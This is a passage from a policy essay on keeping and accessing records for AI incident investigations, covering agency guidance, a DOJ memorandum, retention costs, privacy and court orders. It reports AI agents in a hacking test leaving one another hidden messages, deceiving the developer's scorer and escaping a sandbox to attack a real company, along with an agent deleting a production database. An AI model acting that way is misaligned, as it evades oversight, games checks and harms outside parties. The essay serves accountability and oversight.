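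The agencies also recommend single-use infrastructure where possible, which means giving an agent a fresh machine and discarding it afterwards. This makes it harder for agents to leave one another messages, as OpenAI's agents did, but it could also destroy evidence. Resets of the agents' computers left gaps in many of OpenAI's transcripts, so a developer should copy the logs elsewhere before discarding the machine.

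The guidance has a broader definition of an incident than the state laws do. A "control incident" is one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. It need not hurt anyone or affect anyone outside the company. A near miss is an event that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming a control incident. The message boards that OpenAI's staff noticed in May and June would probably have qualified as a control incident or a near miss.

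Actions caused by an attacker's planted instructions do not count as uninstructed, so EchoLeak, which relied on instructions hidden in an email, would fall outside the definition. Nobody can apply this distinction without the text the agent received, which is another reason to log it.

*Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (gHale, 2026) is aimed especially at models that developers have not yet released or are running with reduced safeguards. The EU AI Act mostly leaves these models out because it excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market. NSA (2026) encourages every organisation that uses AI to adopt the practices, but the law does not require developers to follow them.

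### The Justice Department's memorandum

On 3 December 2026 the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance on how prosecutors should evaluate compliance programmes at companies that develop, deploy or use AI. A compliance programme is the set of controls a company uses to prevent and detect lawbreaking. Prosecutors consider its quality when they decide whether to charge a company and what penalty to seek.

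In *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did*, Robinson (2026) gives the example of an agent that reprices a supplier's contract, emails the supplier and books the order overnight. If the deal leads to a federal investigation, prosecutors are to ask whether the company's records "permit a reliable account" of what the system did, and of the human instructions, decisions, warnings and actions around it. They may also ask whether independent staff could reconstruct an agent's actions across several systems and outside companies, and whether the company can preserve evidence once an investigation begins.

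The memorandum singles out zero data retention, under which a model's provider does not store the customer's prompts and outputs after processing, with exceptions that vary. Prosecutors are to ask whether choosing it was reasonable given the risks, and whether the company kept other evidence. A deployer can probably satisfy them by keeping its own logs. Its position would be weaker if it let an agent sign contracts while neither it nor the provider kept a record.

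The DOJ's memorandum on corporate use of AI states that it "creates no new legal obligations" and requires no particular recordkeeping procedure (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*). It also leaves the definition of each crime unchanged. An AI system's unexpected behaviour does not by itself make the company criminally liable, and weak controls usually do not prove that anyone intended a crime. A company can also get credit for a sensible programme to prevent misconduct, even if it failed.

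Even so, the memorandum may influence what companies keep more than the state laws do. It applies to ordinary businesses as well as frontier developers, and it gives their lawyers a reason to ask about logs before anything goes wrong. But its influence is limited, because prosecutors will ask these questions only in cases that interest them, and an agent can do a great deal of damage without anyone committing a crime.

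### Which rules covered the attack on Hugging Face?

California officials said that the attack did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, GovAI notes. Arnold and Llerena had explained in July why it might not. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, with thresholds that range from bodily injury to more than a billion dollars in damage. The fourth has three conditions:

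1. The model used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert its controls or monitoring.
2. It did so outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour.
3. The way it did so shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

Arnold and Llerena thought the first condition debatable, because the agents might simply have used every available means to solve their tasks. METR's August report considerably strengthened the case for deception by finding that the agents were mainly trying to learn how to fool OpenAI's scorer. The second condition is arguably met too, because ExploitGym was designed to test hacking, not whether agents would deceive OpenAI or attack a real company. The third is the hardest to satisfy, because nobody was injured and the financial damage was limited.

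Arnold and Llerena point out that officials often need detailed information to decide whether an incident meets these conditions, but have no right to a report until it does. Even if OpenAI had been obliged to report, the state laws would have required little more than the date and a short summary. Arnold and Llerena list questions that a useful report would answer, such as how hard the sandbox was to escape, what pressures the task put on the agents and whether anyone had seen similar behaviour before. OpenAI and METR later answered several of these from transcripts and internal alerts that no state law had required OpenAI to keep.

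OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, according to GovAI, but how much it had to tell them is debatable. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased model, and the Act excludes testing before a model goes on the market unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. A test that was meant to stay in a sandbox but reached the public internet fits neither category well. GovAI adds that the EU rules do not require an independent investigation of an incident or require developers to share what they learn with the rest of the industry.

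The high-risk logging rules were not in force, and they would not have applied anyway, because a company's internal hacking test is not a high-risk use. So none of the AI laws described here clearly required OpenAI to keep the May transcripts, the disk that held the first message board or the weights of the research model. A court can order a company to preserve evidence for a lawsuit, but an order prompted by the attack on Hugging Face would have come too late for the Artifactory installation, which OpenAI had already replaced.

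### The case against detailed mandates

One reasonable objection to having the law list what developers must keep is cost, though storage is probably the smaller part of it. Suppose a developer handles a billion requests a day and stores 20 kilobytes for each, roughly 5,000 tokens of English text. Six months of logs would take up about 3,650 terabytes. At a typical cloud price of around $20 per terabyte a month, storing them would cost about $73,000 a month, a negligible expense for a company of that size. Long agent sessions would cost more to store. The staff needed to secure the logs, remove private data and answer official requests would also cost more, and these costs would burden small companies most.

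Arnold and Llerena want more reporting, but to limit the cost of compliance they suggest regular reports instead of one for each release, and a simple notice straight after an incident with the details to follow. They also warn that if a duty to report begins only when a company carries out a risk assessment, the company has a reason to skip the assessment or do it badly. A rule on records could create a similar incentive. For example, if developers had to keep every chain of thought that a monitor flagged, the easiest way to comply would be to set the monitor to flag fewer.

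Another objection is that a detailed list would soon be out of date. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and the only detailed list in Article 12 covers systems that match faces and other biometric data. A list written for chatbots in 2023 might have required developers to keep prompts and answers, but not the messages between agents or the summaries that replace an agent's earlier instructions. But leaving the details to later standards, as the Act did, also caused problems. The standards were late, the high-risk rules were delayed, and companies still don't know exactly what to log.

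Developers can also comply with detailed rules without keeping useful records. A developer could fill in every heading of Annex IV with accurate but general statements that would be useless after an incident. Officials can easily check whether a document exists, but judging whether an outsider could use it to explain what a system did takes time and skill. To test the records directly, an auditor could pick an ordinary agent run from three months earlier and ask the developer to show what text the model received, which version was running and what the tools returned. A developer that couldn't do this would fail the test, even if its paperwork was complete.

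These objections are strongest against a long statutory list of required records. They are much weaker against a duty to stop deleting the relevant records once a developer suspects an incident, because the developer already has those records and the duty would rarely arise. That duty would not help if the developer had never logged the run, so some minimum everyday logging would still be necessary. Arnold and Llerena recommend giving an agency limited power to revise what developers must report as the technology changes, and the same approach would suit the list of records they must keep.

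## How long should records last, and who should be able to read them?

The law mostly lets developers decide how long to keep their logs. Cost is rarely a good reason to delete plain-text logs. Suppose a developer's agents complete a million runs a day, each with 10,000 tokens of text. English text takes up about four bytes per token, so the logs grow by 40 gigabytes a day, or about 15 terabytes a year, which fits on one large hard drive. At $20 per terabyte a month, storing a full year of logs costs about $300 a month. Generating one day's text at $1 per million tokens would cost $10,000, while storing it for a year would cost about $10.

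Long runs, images and copies of the agent's environment take up much more space. The table assumes a million runs a day.

| Kept from each run | Size per run | A year's worth | Monthly cost of storing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tokens of text | 40 KB | 15 TB | $300 |
| 5 million tokens of text | 20 MB | 7,300 TB | $146,000 |
| 100 screenshots of 500 KB each | 50 MB | 18,250 TB | $365,000 |
| A copy of the agent's 10 GB disk | 10 GB | 3.65 million TB | $73 million |

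Many transcripts from the attack on Hugging Face ran to millions of tokens. A developer with a million runs of that length a day would already be spending about $5 million a day to generate the text, so it could afford to store it. Copying every agent's whole disk isn't feasible, but agents often start from the same standard disk, so a developer can store that disk once and save only the files each agent changed. If those files average 10 MB a run, storing a year's worth costs about $73,000 a month. The developer can reserve full copies for suspected incidents.

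### The privacy case for deleting early

Privacy is a much better reason to delete records. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages. Agents read inboxes and shared folders, so their logs also contain messages from people who have never used the system.

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, organisations must collect no more personal data than they need and keep it in identifiable form no longer than their purpose requires, but the regulation sets no fixed time limit. A developer would probably struggle to justify keeping every conversation for ten years in case an investigator wanted one. It would have a better case for logging the actions of an agent that can spend customers' money and keeping those logs for a stated period.

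Stored logs can also leak. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had left a database open to the internet. It held more than a million log entries, including chat histories and secret keys.

Removing names from records gives users only limited protection. In 2006 AOL published about 20 million search queries from some 650,000 users, after replacing each name with a number. Reporters at The New York Times soon identified one user, a woman in Georgia, from her searches. Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from data that organisations had tried to disguise. They also warn that collecting less data can leave too little detail to trace an incident.

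### The preservation order against OpenAI

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for using its articles to train models, and other publishers have since joined the case. They asked for logs of ChatGPT's outputs because these might show the model reproducing their work.

OpenAI normally erases a chat within 30 days of the user deleting it. In May 2025 a magistrate judge ordered the company to keep such data indefinitely. The order covered ordinary ChatGPT accounts and most business customers who use OpenAI's API, but not ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu. In *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands*, OpenAI's chief operating officer called the order an overreach that conflicted with the company's promises to users (Lightcap, 2025).

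OpenAI's general duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025 under the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). The company must still keep the logs it had already set aside, except those from users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It must also keep saving logs from accounts linked to websites that the publishers named. This targeted duty seems much better than the original order because it preserves the evidence most likely to matter without keeping the deleted chats of people who have nothing to do with the case.

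The publishers did not automatically get to read the preserved logs. According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, the Times first asked for 1.4 billion conversations. The court eventually ordered OpenAI to produce a sample of 20 million without identifying details. eWeek's *OpenAI Ordered to Hand Over 20M ChatGPT Logs* reports that the magistrate judge found the sample relevant and the privacy safeguards sufficient. A district judge upheld the order on 5 January 2026, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Faces Sanctions Fight Over ChatGPT Logs*. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March the magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs, from before the company introduced a filter against reproducing protected text.

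A sample suits a copyright case because the publishers want to know how often the system reproduces their articles. If that happens in one conversation in a million, 20 million conversations should contain about 20 examples. But a sample is nearly useless for finding out what happened to one person. If OpenAI had drawn its 20 million at random from 1.4 billion, any particular conversation would have had a 1.4% chance of being included.

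The parties still disagree about what survived. In July 2026 News Plaintiffs (2026) asked the court to penalise OpenAI, alleging that it had deleted billions of conversations or made them unsearchable by compressing them. *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) reports the publishers' claim that an OpenAI employee's testimony contradicted the company's earlier statements. OpenAI rejects the accusations and cites the protection of its users, according to 24matins' *La guerre du copyright entre la presse américain et OpenAI* (2026). It also accuses the Times of secretly deleting evidence of its own use of OpenAI's models. Whoever is right, a duty to keep logs should include keeping them searchable, because an assessor with limited time may be unable to use an archive that takes months to unpack.

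### When privacy controls slow an investigation

A developer's own engineers may not be allowed to read its logs. In August and early September 2025, three separate faults worsened the answers of Anthropic's Claude models. One sent some requests to the wrong servers, affecting 16% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model in the worst hour. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The third sometimes made the software overlook the most likely next fragment of text.

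Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) says that the company's privacy controls limit how and when engineers can read users' conversations, especially those that users haven't reported as feedback. Engineers therefore couldn't examine the exchanges they needed to identify or reproduce the faults. Anthropic's tests had also missed the decline in quality, and the faults were harder to diagnose because they overlapped and produced different symptoms on different platforms. The postmortem doesn't estimate how much the privacy controls delayed the diagnosis.

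For faults like these, the simplest approach is to ask the user for permission to read the logs. Someone who complains about a bad answer usually wants an engineer to look at it. Ezell and colleagues note that people who send OpenAI feedback can include the conversation's ID, which lets the company find the logs. Asking wouldn't work for misuse, since an attacker is unlikely to agree.

### What zero data retention rules out

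A hospital or law firm may want zero data retention, under which the provider doesn't store the customer's prompts or the answers, because a thief who breaks in won't find patients' or clients' secrets and a court can't make the provider hand over text it doesn't have. Lightcap writes that this is why the 2025 order did not affect these customers. Willison thought the order might lead other paying customers to switch to providers whose retention promises no court had overridden.

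Suppose the hotel-booking company whose agent deleted the production database had used zero data retention. If the company kept its own log, an assessor would lose only the provider's copy, which they could have used to check that nobody had altered the company's log. If the company kept no log, the assessor would probably never learn that a wrong guide had misled the agent.

The provider also can't search past sessions to check whether the same fault has affected other customers, as OpenAI did with its own stored runs, or to connect an attacker's requests across several accounts. Ezell and colleagues accept that a full investigation may be impossible in such cases. They suggest strict rules on who qualifies for zero data retention, which could reduce misuse.

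Providers could reasonably offer zero data retention for agents only to customers that keep their own logs, especially now that US prosecutors may ask whether choosing it was sensible. The provider could still keep a hash of each request and answer to confirm later that the customer's copy is unaltered. Someone might work out a short prompt by hashing likely guesses until one matches, so the customer should add a secret random number to the text before it is hashed.

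### Four ways to keep less

Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep complete logs for a short default period and extend it when an incident investigation needs more time. They cite Anthropic, which at the time kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if the content broke its usage policy.

This works only if someone notices the incident before the logs expire. Suppose half of all incidents come to light within 60 days, and half of the remainder in each further 60 days. If the developer keeps its logs for *T* days, the share of incidents it discovers in time is:

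*share = 1 − 2^(−T/60)*

This gives 29% for 30 days, 65% for 90 days, 88% for 180 days and 99% for a year. The 60-day figure is an assumption, but OpenAI's agents started leaving notices for one another in May 2026, and incident responders did not understand what was happening until July. Thirty days is probably too short for agents. Six months, the minimum in the EU's rules for high-risk systems, looks much safer.

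Ezell and colleagues would also let developers keep logs for longer, even without an incident, when agents help with financial decisions, can make purchases from users' accounts or view material about weapons. This limits the intrusion to cases where the evidence is most likely to matter. But a developer can misjudge the risk in advance. The PocketOS deletion, for example, began with a routine task on a staging site. The scaffold could therefore extend retention automatically whenever an agent deletes something or uses a credential it wasn't given.

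A developer can encrypt its logs and divide the key so that no single organisation can open them. Suppose the key is 42. The developer picks a secret step, say 5, and adds it once, twice and three times to get 47, 52 and 57. It keeps 47, gives 52 to a regulator and 57 to an independent custodian, and destroys the original key. The developer and the custodian can compare their numbers and see that they differ by 10 over two steps, so the step is 5 and the key is 42. Someone with only one of the numbers can't work out the step. Real systems work in much the same way, but with enormous numbers and a slightly different kind of arithmetic.

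A divided key also makes deletion easier. Once two of the three holders destroy their parts of the key, nobody can read the logs or any forgotten backups of them. A hash chain that covers the encrypted entries stays intact. The main weakness is that the developer originally had both the text and the whole key, so the others have to trust that it kept no copy of either.

A developer can keep only the metadata (times, versions, account numbers and tool names) and delete the text. For the booking agent, this might show that it called the storage tool at 14:04:33, shortly after an employee approved something, but it would not show what the employee approved or what the guide advised. Metadata is useful for finding out which systems an incident affected and whose full logs to request, but it is a poor basis for explaining an agent's decision. It can also be sensitive, because it can reveal, for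 example, that someone used a mental health chatbot every night for a month.

Privacy is a weaker argument against keeping records of a developer's internal tests and training runs, because fewer of them contain users' conversations. A developer that deletes all its test transcripts after 30 days can't reasonably say it is protecting its customers. The records can still contain stolen passwords or other companies' data, as OpenAI's transcripts did, so access needs to be restricted.

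### When records can be used in court

Developers also have a legal reason to keep fewer records, because the other side in a lawsuit can demand any that are relevant. In the order that covered the 88 million logs, the magistrate judge also told OpenAI to hand over parts of its president's journal. Executives who read about this may decide to write less down.

A company can also have its lawyers direct an investigation, so that the findings may qualify as confidential legal advice. Companies already do this after data breaches. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023), in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, found that lawyers often restrict what forensic investigators write down and who sees their conclusions. As a result, the company's engineers may not learn how to prevent the next breach. In the US, this confidentiality generally protects communications with lawyers but not the underlying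 facts, so a court could still order a company to produce an agent's transcript.

Penalties for destroying evidence make it riskier to delete records, but US federal courts can impose the harshest ones only in limited circumstances. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a company has to preserve electronic records once it should expect a lawsuit. If it fails to take reasonable steps and the records are permanently lost, the court can order measures to repair the harm to the other side. The court can tell a jury to assume the records were unfavourable only if it finds that the company meant to deprive the other side of them. A company that routinely deletes everything after 30 days will usually avoid these penalties if the records are gone before anyone knows of an incident.

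A company may profit even from destroying records deliberately. Suppose a transcript would add $100 million to the damages, and a court has a 20% chance of finding out that the company destroyed it. The penalty would have to be more than $500 million for the company to lose money on average by destroying it. If a court that finds out merely assumes the transcript was damaging and awards the $100 million, the company still gains on average. Tamper-evident logs help because they make it more likely that a court will find out.

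A safe harbour instead protects a company that cooperates. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes protecting developers from legal liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. It also suggests that developers could pay a deposit before joining and get it back in stages as long as they participate in good faith. A developer that destroyed its logs could then lose its deposit without anyone having to prove what was in them.

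A broad safe harbour would be hard to defend. If reporting the attack had protected OpenAI from every claim, Hugging Face might have had to pay for the damage itself. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) treats liability for severe harms, without a blanket safe harbour, as the backstop for other rules. GovAI's proposal to try safe harbours on a small scale first is sensible, since nobody knows how much more developers would disclose under them. A narrow safe harbour could reduce a regulator's fine for a company that reports early and preserves its logs, while leaving victims free to sue.

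Limiting what parties can use in court may offer a better balance. US law keeps the NTSB's accident reports out of lawsuits for damages, but the parties can still use the facts its investigators collected. A 2005 US law similarly protects the analyses that hospitals send to patient safety organisations, but not the patients' original medical records. A similar rule for AI would protect an engineer's frank opinion about why a model attacked someone, but not the transcript of the attack or any warning written before it. Engineers might still hesitate to write warnings that could later be used in court.

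### Victims need the same records

*Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, by Cen, Ismael and Zheng, describes how people who challenge AI systems often lose before a court considers what the system did. A court may require them to show why they need the evidence, which they can't do without seeing some of it. The company can also object that disclosure would reveal trade secrets, invade users' privacy or cost too much. These can be good reasons to limit access to records, but a company can also use them as excuses to withhold evidence.

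Cen and colleagues compare two cases about TrueAllele, a program that analyses DNA evidence. A California court refused a defendant access to the program's code, partly because published descriptions of its method were available. A New Jersey court granted access in 2021. It helped the defence there that someone had already examined a similar program, whose code contained a choice that did not appear in its documentation and was later shown to overestimate the likelihood of guilt.

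Short retention and restricted access can keep people from investigating how a tool affected a decision about them. In a Canadian case, an applicant challenged a visa refusal after officers had used a tool called Chinook to display applicants' details. The department had deleted the tool's spreadsheets, as it did daily. The court treated Chinook as a way of organising information and did not give the applicant access to the officers' working notes, so the applicant couldn't investigate whether the display had influenced the decision.

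Cen and colleagues propose a three-part test for disputes over access:

1. Could the person prove the claim with the company's access, but not with what they have now? If not, the request fails.
2. Does the requested access offer at least as much benefit for its risk as the minimum access needed to reproduce the alleged harm? The benefit is what the person would otherwise have to spend to get equivalent access. The risk is the company's expected loss from granting it.
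3. Can the company offer a safer alternative that serves the same purpose? For example, it might offer a sample of its logs or supervised testing.

Suppose a rejected job applicant asks for the entire screening model. Recreating it would cost $10 million, and the company's risk is $2 million, a ratio of 5. Running the model on the applicant's own file would be enough to reproduce the decision. That access is worth $1 million and carries a risk of $100,000, a ratio of 10, so only the smaller request succeeds.

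The test usefully treats different kinds of access as substitutes, so a company can protect its most sensitive material without blocking the claim. But the amounts would be very hard to estimate, and the formula suits models better than logs. Someone with enough money could train a similar model, but could not recreate a deleted record of what an agent did. Cen and colleagues would let a company refuse access if it accepts that the court may assume the worst about what it withheld. That would help a victim who is suing for money, but not an investigator who wants to prevent the next accident.

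### Who should hold the records and decide who sees them?

| Access | Best suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public release | Letting anyone check a developer's account | It can expose private data or working attack methods |
| Vetted investigators on site | Private or dangerous material | The developer may control the terms |
| A regulator with the power to compel | Developers that refuse to cooperate | It needs skilled staff, and its power usually stops at the border |
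| An independent custodian | Records that a developer might lose or destroy | It gives thieves another target |

Public release works well for selected transcripts, such as the one Anthropic published from Mythos 5's attack, but is a poor default for customers' conversations.

Ezell and colleagues recommend on-site programmes or special interfaces with technical support for investigators who need deeper access. METR's work at OpenAI showed that such a visit can be productive, but that much depends on the host's terms. In the lawsuit against OpenAI, the company gave the publishers two virtual computers to search its training data. In November 2024, the publishers lost programs and search results stored on one of them. They had spent more than 150 hours on the searches and blamed OpenAI's engineers. OpenAI replied that a change the publishers had requested wiped the folder structure on a temporary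 drive, and that they only had to repeat the searches. Investigators working on a company's machines should have somewhere to keep notes and results that the company can't alter.

A regulator that can compel disclosure doesn't need a developer's invitation to read its records. Writing about pre-release tests, the Institute for Security and Technology points out that a government body could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors while there are only about five frontier developers. The same is probably true of investigations. The regulator would also need the power to stop the deletion of records at short notice.

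An independent custodian could receive encrypted logs as a developer creates them and keep them even if the developer went bankrupt. The case for this is much stronger for internal tests of dangerous models than for ordinary use, because often nobody outside the developer holds any evidence of those tests. Sending a custodian every ChatGPT conversation would make little sense, because a second copy would be another chance for a breach. For ordinary use, the custodian could hold only hashes of the logs and part of the decryption key.

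A court could order a custodian to release records, just as it can with a developer, so the arrangement needs rules about who may request them and for what purpose. Whoever holds the records should log every time someone opens them, so that people whose conversations become evidence can find out who has read them.
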